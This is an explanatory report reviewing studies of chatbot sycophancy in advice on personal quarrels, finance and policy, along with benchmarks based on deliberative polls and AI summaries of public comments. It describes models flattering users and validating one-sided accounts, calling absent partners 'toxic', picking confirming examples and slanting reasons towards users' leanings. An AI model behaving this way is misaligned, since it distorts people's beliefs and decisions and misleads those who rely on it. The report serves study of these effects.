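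Given the same conversations without special instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both endorsed the user at rates much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the critical one's. The agreeable chatbot therefore resembles what people probably got from those products in 2025, whereas no product on the market resembles the critical one.

An exploratory analysis of the chats supports the idea that the agreeable chatbot influenced people by leaving out the other person's point of view. It raised that point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical chatbot did so far more often. Participants didn't seem to notice the omission. In their written reflections, 7% of those with the agreeable chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live study they were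 13% more inclined to return to the agreeable chatbot for similar questions.

### Whether people act on the advice

A changed rating on a questionnaire matters less if nobody acts on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, followed people for longer. The 2,302 participants were representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

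By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised this share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while instructing it to be more cautious or more concrete made no clear difference. People weren't much warier when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as most severe, 62% reported following the advice, though the rate was higher for problems of moderate severity.

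Chatbots offer suggestions even in a chat about gardening, and most people will say they followed one, as 59.5% of the control group did. The 16-point difference between the groups is more reliable than either percentage, because both groups answered the same question and people were assigned to them at random. But it still depends on what people remembered and were willing to report, and those who had confided a serious problem may have felt more pressure to say that something came of it. The survey also can't distinguish a person who called an estranged brother because GPT-4o suggested it from one who had planned the call for weeks. The trial therefore supports the claim that people take such advice seriously, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of users do things they wouldn't have done otherwise.

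The advice did not leave people feeling better than a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined ten or so questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and the like into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who said they had followed the advice reported higher well-being, but so did people who had followed advice about hobbies, so this may reflect a difference between people who act on suggestions and people who don't.

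Luettgau and colleagues found little dangerous advice. A filter flagged replies for regeneration, and manual checks after the study found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such message. Commercial chatbots don't necessarily have such a filter, and this one checked only for harm, so a reply that left out a spouse's side of an argument could easily pass. Using an automated grader, the researchers found no overall link between the model's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they broke sycophancy into parts, flattery and validation-seeking were associated with people following advice more, but they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

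### In real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. To find out, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used software to read the conversations so that they never saw an individual's chat. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values.

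A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for each form and graded it from none to severe.

| Potential for | Example of a moderate case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model validates a questionable belief | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks the model who is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
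| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are extreme ones. They include a model confirming a user's delusion about a government plot and a user who hands over decisions in every part of life. An ordinary quarrel in which the model agrees too readily would more likely count as mild or moderate. The moderate and severe cases together made up less than 1% of conversations about software, but about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. (A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study puts the last figure nearer 9.5%.)

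The patterns in these conversations match the experiments. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the model might have distorted beliefs, well ahead of invented facts, and the most common subject was what a third person was thinking or feeling. Claude labelled partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "narcissistic" after hearing from only one member of the couple. In other chats it wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Users usually took an active part, repeatedly asking "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and they rarely objected to the answer.

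The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed. They found evidence of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, including some with people who had sent a message Claude wrote and returned to say "it wasn't me", and evidence of distorted belief in 0.048%. These are probably undercounts, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

These figures measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. A user who repeatedly asks who is right may be weighing the answers against advice from friends. A partner whom Claude calls abusive may be abusive, and neither Claude nor the model that graded the chat could check. The study doesn't compare Claude with human advisers, and a loyal friend can be quick to call someone's boyfriend toxic. The grading is also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 did it, and the researchers report that over 95% of its grades fell within one level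 of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, which leaves room for considerable disagreement about what is severe.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was still true when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. A company that trained a model on such ratings would risk rewarding disempowering replies. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly favoured such replies nor discouraged them, so users' ratings don't necessarily lead to a worse model.

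### Leaning towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Flattery can slant a model's personal advice, and some models also lean towards particular answers, whoever is asking. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas, asking the models either to predict what a person would do or to advise them. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

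When the choice was between acting and leaving things alone, the models usually endorsed leaving things alone, and did so more than people did. The models thus exaggerated a human tendency that psychologists call omission bias. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, a bias people did not share.

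Suppose somebody has seen a friend's husband with another woman. A model that leans towards "no" advises silence if they ask "Should I tell her?" and advises telling her if they ask "Should I keep this from her?" The facts are the same and both replies may come with sensible reasons, so a person who asks only once can't tell that the wording decided the advice. The bias towards inaction favours silence either way, so it reinforces the bias towards "no" in the first version and opposes it in the second.

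These biases may be too unstable to plan around. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that such effects undermine earlier conclusions about models' moral views. This instability is itself a problem for people seeking advice. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the dilemmas, warned in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* against relying uncritically on answers that only appear compelling.

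The two kinds of slant can also conflict. A user who has decided to cut off a parent and asks for approval may get it from a sycophantic model, while a user who asks neutrally whether to do so may hear that it is better to wait. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger in ordinary conversations.

### What helps

The remedies that are easiest to add to a product have had the least effect. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Changing a warm, chatty reply to a neutral, machine-like one did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that labels warning of a model's sycophancy also change what people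 think of the system without reliably reducing its influence on them.

The user's wording has more effect. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations with different text added. Asking for reassurance or mentioning distress often made the models more affirming. Telling them to judge independently, or opening with a line that challenged the user's view, tended to make them less affirming. These effects were clearest when the models had to agree or disagree with a statement. On open-ended requests for advice, which is how most people ask, the models stayed highly affirming under most wordings.

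*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that prompts against sycophancy can make a model more critical of written arguments without making it more critical when it gives personal advice. The study tried two prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The share of positive verdicts on people's written arguments fell from 54.5% to 13.6% with one prompt and 27.3% with the other, though these percentages suggest a test of only 22 arguments. On personal advice, the model explicitly validated the user in 88% of replies without either prompt, and in 97% and 90% with them. It accepted the user's framing of the situation at least 93% of the time, with or without the prompts.

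This may be because a general request for honesty adds no new information. A model that has only the user's version of the quarrel can be frank about that version and still miss what the other person would say. Prompts that supply the other side look more promising, but there is less evidence for them. In one technique from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, the model rewrites the user's message from another person's point of view and then responds to the rewritten message. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this technique to obtain critical replies for training, but they describe the methods in that earlier work as having limited effect. Stanford University reports that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, but gives no figures.

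The strongest results come from retraining. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model read an account of a conflict, list the other people with a stake in it and keep the most relevant. The model then wrote a range of replies and judged whether each person, including the user, would find each reply unacceptable. Replies that it predicted nobody would reject became the preferred examples in further training. For a user who wanted AI to write the peer reviews they owed a conference, the model considered the papers' authors, the official in charge of the reviews and the user's partner.

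After this training, models cleared writers whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. When given accounts of the same conflict from each side, they cleared both narrators 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%. They endorsed harmful plans 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%. Some models overcorrected at first, replying as if they were the injured party and describing their own hurt feelings. A further round of training corrected this.

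These improvements are large, but a model scored them and no users took part, so it is unknown whether people would make better decisions with the franker adviser or would tolerate its frankness. As with any prompt, the model also has only the user's account of the other people, so if the user describes someone unfairly, the model will imagine them unfairly.

Users can borrow the test with flipped pairs. The writer of the Christmas post could start a new conversation and describe the same day as the sister-in-law might, in the first person and without saying which side is his. If the chatbot clears her as readily as it cleared him, its verdict on him means very little, though the reasons it gives on her behalf may still be worth reading. Asking both "should I apologise?" and "should I let it go?" similarly exposes a bias towards answering "no". Each check takes a few minutes, but no experiment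 has tested either with users.

The sister-in-law may also have reasons that aren't in either version, such as an earlier conversation with her husband about keeping the day quiet. Cheng told Stanford University that, for now, people should not use AI as a substitute for other people in these matters. For this writer, that would mean talking to his brother before deciding whether to apologise.

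## Advising people on financial, strategic and policy choices

When someone asks a chatbot how to invest savings or whether to support a tax, there is usually no other person whose side the chatbot can't hear, as there is in a quarrel. The chatbot can still favour the view the person started with, but it can also supply facts and arithmetic that the person lacked. Experiments on these choices have produced more encouraging results than those on quarrels, though the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

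### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave Americans 30 tasks. Some were financial, such as estimating a tax bill or splitting $1,000 for one year between a savings account and a stock-market fund, which usually earns more but can fall. Some were strategic, such as deciding how much to pay into a pot shared with two strangers. Others concerned policy, such as deciding whether to support a measure that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. The tasks came from earlier work by other economists, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited a theory. Most of the tasks earned people real money, usually a few dollars.

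About 1,500 people made ten decisions each. For every decision, each person read the description, answered two comprehension questions and recorded which way they were leaning, such as "more in savings". The software then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot or a chat with a more sycophantic one, and they made their final choice.

The chats lasted about three minutes and ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot had a hidden prompt to hold a friendly, concise conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same prompt plus a one-sentence instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each chat opened with a ready-made message stating the person's leaning, which about 86% of people sent unedited.

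The researchers defined polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had first leaned opposite ways. In a made-up example, people leaning towards the fund put an average of 60% of their money into it without a chat, and people leaning towards savings put in 40%, a gap of 20 points. If the averages after a chat are 56% and 44%, the gap is 12 points and the chat has reduced polarisation. The measure does not show whether 56% is a wiser choice than 60%.

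To combine results in dollars with ratings of inflation, Conlon and Schwardmann expressed every gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices spread. Without a chat, the gap between the two camps was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both camps moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It came close to widening by a statistically significant amount in only one, setting a price for two bags of coffee.

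Some of this narrowing may be an artefact. Three tasks had only two possible answers, so a person who wavered could only switch to the other side, which looks like moderation. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with people's stated certainty, the narrowing fell from 0.21 (the estimate that adjusts for person and task) to 0.13.

Either figure would have surprised most specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two camps' choices further apart.

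### How one-sided reasons can moderate a choice

The researchers had listed 201 considerations that might come up in the thirty tasks and noted which way each one pointed. A model judge marked the ones that the chatbot raised, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. The researchers used these ratings to calculate the ordinary chatbot's 29-point tilt towards considerations that supported the person's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations in a conversation supported that leaning.

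The remaining 38% may have more influence. Someone who leans towards the fund has probably already thought of its higher returns. If a reply mentions the returns, praises a long-term outlook and warns that one year leaves little time to recover from a fall, two of its three points support the leaning. But the warning may be the only new point, and may lead the person to put in 56% instead of the 60% that had seemed right.

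One published chat shows this happening. The participant was leaning towards paying little into the shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.2 and split three ways. The ordinary chatbot said holding back was tempting. It also worked out that each dollar paid in would return only 40 cents to the person who paid it, but that each player would finish with $3.60 if all three put in their full $3. The participant paid in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning, who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, received only reassurance and paid in nothing. These chats illustrate the mechanism but don't prove it, because the researchers chose them as examples.

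Other results suggest that people were learning something, since they made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. The moderation was no greater in tasks that people spent longer on, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, or that people may discount praise they expect from a chatbot. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

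The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning, and 77% of its considerations did so. With this chatbot, the moderating effect almost disappeared. The gap was only 0.03 narrower than with no chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across tasks, the share of supporting reasons predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did.

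This chatbot also made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, while improving their accuracy less. This weakens part of the researchers' case, because in tasks without a correct answer they treat greater certainty as a sign that the advice improved people's decisions. More moderate choices aren't always better either. Someone who needs the $1,000 for a deposit next year has good reason to keep nearly all of it in savings, and a chat that moves them towards the average does some harm.

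The ordinary chatbot in the experiment seems fairly typical. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing reasons, though about two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot.

### When the chatbot supplies the evidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), the chatbot controlled all the evidence, whereas the chatbot in the previous experiment could add to what a person knew about a decision. In the study, 557 people played a game based on a 1960 psychology experiment. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up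 by two.

Bayes' rule shows why agreeable examples mislead. To compare two possible rules, a careful reasoner updates like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under rule A ÷ chance of the example under rule B).

Suppose the narrow rule allows 8 sequences, the wide rule allows 80 including those 8, and the player thinks the two rules are equally likely. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The chance of seeing that sequence is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 80 under the wide one, so the odds become 10 to 1 for the narrow rule, a probability of 91%. After a second such example, the odds are 100 to 1. This is correct if the examples are a random sample from the true rule. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the player's guess would have offered 8, 10, 12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence of which rule is true. A random example from the wide rule would have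 contradicted the narrow guess nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths proved a general version of this. When players see examples that agree with their guesses, the average belief across many players stays where the first clue put it, but each player becomes surer of whichever rule he or she happened to guess. The results of Batista and Griffiths' experiment broadly matched the theory.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
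|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples worked best. Most players who saw them still missed the rule, but they were no longer confident in a wrong one. A chatbot told to flatter people, but not told which examples to choose, had a success rate of 11.8%, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise.

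The game took about five minutes, participants had no strong feelings about the answer, and the chatbot was their only source of evidence. An investor can also look up past returns, so the experiment is a better guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for examples that fit their theory than to how chatbots affect investment decisions.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Short chats with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

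The third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts, while others only affirmed people's views or disagreed with them. One-sided facts caused most of the change in people's views, and validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. This agrees with the results of the thirty decisions, where the balance of reasons mattered more than flattery. Checking whether a chatbot's facts and reasons are one-sided is therefore more useful than watching for compliments.

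### Why the studies seem to disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people together, while sycophancy entrenched them in the experiments on politics and personal conflicts. The results differ mostly because the studies made different comparisons.

| What people judged | What the researchers compared | Effect of an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty mostly economic choices | An ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no chat | The two camps moved closer |
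| Four political issues | A sycophantic chatbot, a disagreeable one and a chat about cats and dogs, with an ordinary chatbot in the first two experiments | No effect on views, by Conlon and Schwardmann's account |
| A hidden number rule | An ordinary chatbot and several ways of choosing examples | Fewer people found the rule than with random examples |
| Who was at fault in a quarrel | An agreeable chatbot and a critical one | Not measured |

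Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic chatbot left the two camps about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. From that comparison alone, they could have correctly reported that sycophancy polarises people. Their comparison with people who had no chat doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the ordinary chatbot brought the camps closer together and the extra sycophancy cancelled that effect. In personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite instructions but had no such group, so nobody knows where "no chat" would fall between them.

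The outcomes measured also differ, and people may be keener to protect their view of how far they were in the right than a choice about $1,000. Most of the economic tasks put only a few dollars at stake, while a quarrel can involve a marriage or a friendship. A chatbot asked about a shared pot can also work out the payoffs, but one asked about a quarrel has only what the user has typed. This difference may be the most important, because the evidence for moderation points to useful information as its cause. No experiment has tested that by running both kinds of problem with the same chatbots and the same no-chat group.

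The experiments that weren't about quarrels also have limits. The experiment with thirty decisions compares a three-minute chat with no chat, but it leaves out subjects tied to people's identity, where Conlon and Schwardmann say the effects could be worse. The political experiments cover such subjects, but their clearest effects come from chatbots instructed to take a side. The number game isolates the effect of selected evidence but has no group that worked without a chatbot.

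The effects also vary between people. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their economic choices more than others did. In the research on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies raised people's sense of being in the right most among those who thought well of AI. Both findings could mean that chatbots have more influence on people who trust them, for better or worse.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

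Policy questions often have no correct answer to measure advice against, and bringing people's opinions closer together isn't necessarily an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposed using deliberative polls as the standard instead. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in average opinion indicates what the public might think with more time and information.

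The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls, which a Stanford laboratory ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to the model about travel.

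About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chat had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals also tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This happened on the questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel instead. The six models had very similar effects. The shifts were modest compared with those in earlier experiments that instructed models to persuade.

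One argument for using deliberative polls as the yardstick is that people who disagree about a tax can still agree on a fair way to think about it, so nobody has to decide in advance which opinions a model ought to encourage. Participants in these polls meet people who disagree with them and hear from experts on several sides, so their changes of mind are more likely to rest on reasons they would endorse. This yardstick fits the distinction between influence and distortion better than a rule against changing people's opinions, under which informing someone would count as a fault.

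Hewitt and colleagues raise most of the following objections. Somebody has to choose the briefing material and the experts, so the polls aren't free of bias. They also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds in different ways. If a model gave people better information than the poll did, the comparison would count against the model.

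The most serious objection is that the same average change can come from very different changes in individual opinions. If average support for a proposal rises by half a point on a ten-point scale, nearly everyone in the poll might have moved up by half a point, while in the chats half the people might have moved up by three points and the other half down by two, leaving them further apart. In the polls on US politics, the spread of opinion shrank, and so did the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After the chats, the spread grew slightly, although not significantly more than among people who talked about travel, and the gap between the parties barely changed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy but did not test for it.

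A model can also move people in the right direction with bad arguments. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. They would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning, but they wouldn't treat a perfect one as the ideal. That limit is sensible. The benchmark can flag a model whose influence looks wrong, but a good result doesn't show that the individual arguments are sound, so someone would still have to read them.

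### Financial advice and the way people ask

Financial advice can vary even without sycophancy, because a model may give a lot of weight to one word or one ticked box. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of households gave a different one the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current models, once with each answer and with everything else unchanged, and asked what percentage of their financial assets the households should hold in shares.

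Changing a household's answer moved the recommended percentage by 24 to 35 points. The average across all households, including those whose answer stayed the same, was 10 to 16 points. Repeating an identical request moved the percentage by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the model's randomness explains little of these changes. The changes were largest for people under 40.

A change of answer should move the advice somewhat, since people's attitudes do change. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements. It gives the share of a surprising answer that an adviser should believe:

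(ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated by how well the first answer predicts the second, and R² is the share of the variation explained by age, income and other facts about the household. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, the result is (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about a third. So if a household's circumstances suggest the second level of risk and it ticks the third, the best estimate of its attitude is about 2.3. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this method justifies.

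That multiple depends on assumptions, including that most of the change in answers between 2007 and 2009 was noise, even though a financial crisis happened in between. If the answers were much more reliable (ρ = 0.8), six of the seven models would still overreact, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that human advisers would do better, and they measured recommendations, not what happened to anyone's savings.

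Telling the models that the answer about risk was unreliable also raised their recommended allocation to shares from 4% to 22% for households that had refused all financial risk. This corrects the advice for households that ticked the wrong box, but overrides the clearly stated wish of those that meant their answer.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people following its replies through their working lives and retirements. The advice was mostly sound. It involved more saving, more diversified funds and fewer shares from middle age onwards than the participants' actual choices did. It also often raised useful points that people had left out. For example, 84% of replies covered keeping money within easy reach, which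 only 6% of people had mentioned.

Simulated people who followed a language model's replies to men's requests for financial advice had about 4% more wealth at 60 than those who followed its replies to women's, mainly because the model recommended more shares to men. To find out why, researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shares came from differences in what men and women wrote, and about a third from the stated gender alone. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men "strategy" and "crypto".

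Different requests should often get different advice, because someone worried about grocery bills may need a larger cash reserve. The third of the difference that comes from the gender label is harder to defend, because users can't see from the reply that gender affected it. Choukhmane allows that it might reflect a reasonable guess about the user's circumstances. If so, the model should state the guess so that the user can correct it.

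People who had never used AI for financial advice also wrote requests that led to lower recommended saving, and MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts their simulated loss at nearly $100,000 by age 60. A detailed request written by the researchers, with the person's full finances and explicit assumptions about returns and taxes, improved the advice on spending but did not get the model to rebalance people's investments more actively. These amounts all come from a simulation in which people followed the advice every year, so they indicate how far the advice differed and don't predict anyone's actual wealth.

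### A routine for asking advice

These results suggest a routine for people who want to get help from a chatbot and still make the decision themselves. Researchers have tested parts of the routine, but not the whole sequence.

1. Write down your leaning before opening the chat, preferably as a number, with your main reason. Conlon and Schwardmann had everyone record a leaning, which is how they could measure the change. They did not test whether recording it improves a decision.
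2. Describe the situation fully, but leave out the leaning. When the researchers sent chatbots opening messages that differed only in the stated leaning, the replies were 23 points more likely to raise a consideration that matched it. This is good evidence that stating a leaning slants the reply, though nobody compared the final choices of people who stated it and people who didn't. Fuller descriptions improved the spending advice in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues.
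3. Ask for the strongest case against your leaning, and then for the strongest case for it. Disagreeable chatbots made political views less certain, so opposing arguments do have an effect, but that is not the same as better judgement. In the number game, examples chosen to contradict people helped less than random ones. It is therefore worth also looking at evidence that neither you nor the chatbot selected, such as a fund's returns for every year.
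4. If the advice depends on how you feel about something, such as risk, ask for a question that checks your answer. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with scripted clients. When a client's answer differed from an earlier one and the client then said it was a mistake, one clarifying question cut the unwanted change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still followed it. Real clients may give less clear replies.
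5. Compare your final choice with your note, and name the reason for any difference. Look that reason up somewhere else if it is a fact. No experiment has tested this step, but without it a new reason and simple reassurance are hard to tell apart.

For the $1,000, the note might read "60% in the fund, because it earns more". If the final choice is 40% because the money has to pay a deposit next summer, the chat has brought up a fact that should have been part of the decision from the start. If the final choice is 80% and the only reason is still that the fund earns more, the chat has only added confidence.

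## Condensing many people's opinions into one text

If the council asked the whole town about Sunday opening, the library letter would be one of hundreds, and somebody would have to condense them into a page that councillors had time to read. The councillors wouldn't read the letters and the writers wouldn't read each other's, so hardly anybody could tell whether the page was fair.

Public bodies condense many people's opinions in two settings. In a consultation, officials invite comments on a proposal and report what people wrote. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents discuss an issue and make recommendations, so the organisers need summaries along the way and a final text that most members can accept. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say an assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. They want models to read, sort and condense what people say, which would otherwise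 take teams of trained staff, but warn that models' summaries often under-represent minority views.

### All views, shares or common ground

Whoever commissions the text has to choose what it should report. A list of all views gives each distinct reason once, however many people offered it. This suits a council that wants to know what could go wrong, because one person is enough to point out that no buses run on Sundays. A report of shares shows how common each view is. A common-ground statement sets out what people can agree on, which suits a group that has to act together.

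A text that is fair for one purpose can mislead when readers take it for another. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A page with one short statement for each side gives everybody something to agree with, but makes the group look evenly split. Their rule is that a group's share of the text should match its share of the people:

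words for a group = length of the text × (people in the group ÷ all the people).

They built a system around this rule. GPT-4o drafts statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. On four sets of opinions, taken from drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city, the system scored higher than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

### A hundred comments, twelve of them against

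Suppose the council receives 100 comments, of which 88 support Sunday opening and 12 oppose it. Five of the opponents would rather spend the money on the new branch. Four work at the library and don't want Sunday shifts. Three have no Sunday bus and want longer weekday hours instead. The council could respond to each reason differently, for example by asking for volunteers to cover the shifts. A summary can omit or misrepresent these people's views in several ways.

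| Summary | What happens to the twelve opponents |
|---|---|
| "Residents want the library to open on Sundays." | They disappear |
| "Most residents want Sunday opening, but some worry about the cost." | One reason stands in for three, and "some" could mean two people or forty |
| "Residents are split. Supporters cite working families, while opponents cite cost, staffing and transport." | All three reasons survive, but twelve people look like half the town |
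| "Residents support Sunday opening as long as the council can afford it." | An objection becomes a condition that nobody proposed |

A better version is "Of 100 residents, 88 want Sunday opening. Five would rather spend the money on the new branch, four work at the library and don't want Sunday shifts, and three have no Sunday bus." The opponents get 26 words, close to the 24 that the proportional rule would give them in a 200-word report. In a 50-word report they would get six, too few for three reasons. A very short report therefore has to give up either strict proportion or some of the reasons, and the council should know which.

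### How well summaries represent people

The largest test of such summaries uses DeliberationBank, a dataset that Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They asked 300 Americans for an opinion on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote down their own view of one question, rated a summary on a five-point scale and compared it with a second summary. They used four criteria:

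- Representativeness is how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness is how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality is whether it gives a balanced view of the issue.
- Policy approval is whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

The raters had not written the comments that the models summarised. A rater who held a view for an unusual reason might therefore mark a summary down for leaving out that reason, even though none of the comments had mentioned it.

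To compare 18 models on up to 300 opinions per question, the researchers needed far more ratings than people could supply. They first tried ordinary language models as judges, showing them the same opinions and summaries as the human raters. The correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any criterion, so the models' ratings accounted for at most 16% of the variation in people's ratings. The task is hard because the judge has to predict how satisfied one particular person would be from a short statement of that person's opinion.

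Zhu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human responses. On the remaining responses, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best ordinary model, averaged over all the criteria. All the scores for the 18 models come from this judge. It is still a rough guide to any one person's opinion, but its errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of ratings, unless it keeps making the same error on one kind of comment.

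The models' average scores differed little. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 mini scored highest with 0.622 and the smallest Qwen3 model lowest with 0.550. That gap is about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale, where one point equals 0.125. Scores rose as the number of comments grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't make good use of larger collections. It could also mean that the first hundred comments already contain most of the common reasons.

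### Who counts as a minority

An average rating can hide how a summary treats a small group. Suppose a summary of the library comments leaves out the opponents, and the 88 supporters rate it 5 for representativeness while the 12 opponents rate it 1. The average is (88 × 5 + 12 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.52. A summary that covers everyone and gets 4.5 from all 100 people scores slightly lower, so anyone choosing by the average would pick the summary that left out the opponents.

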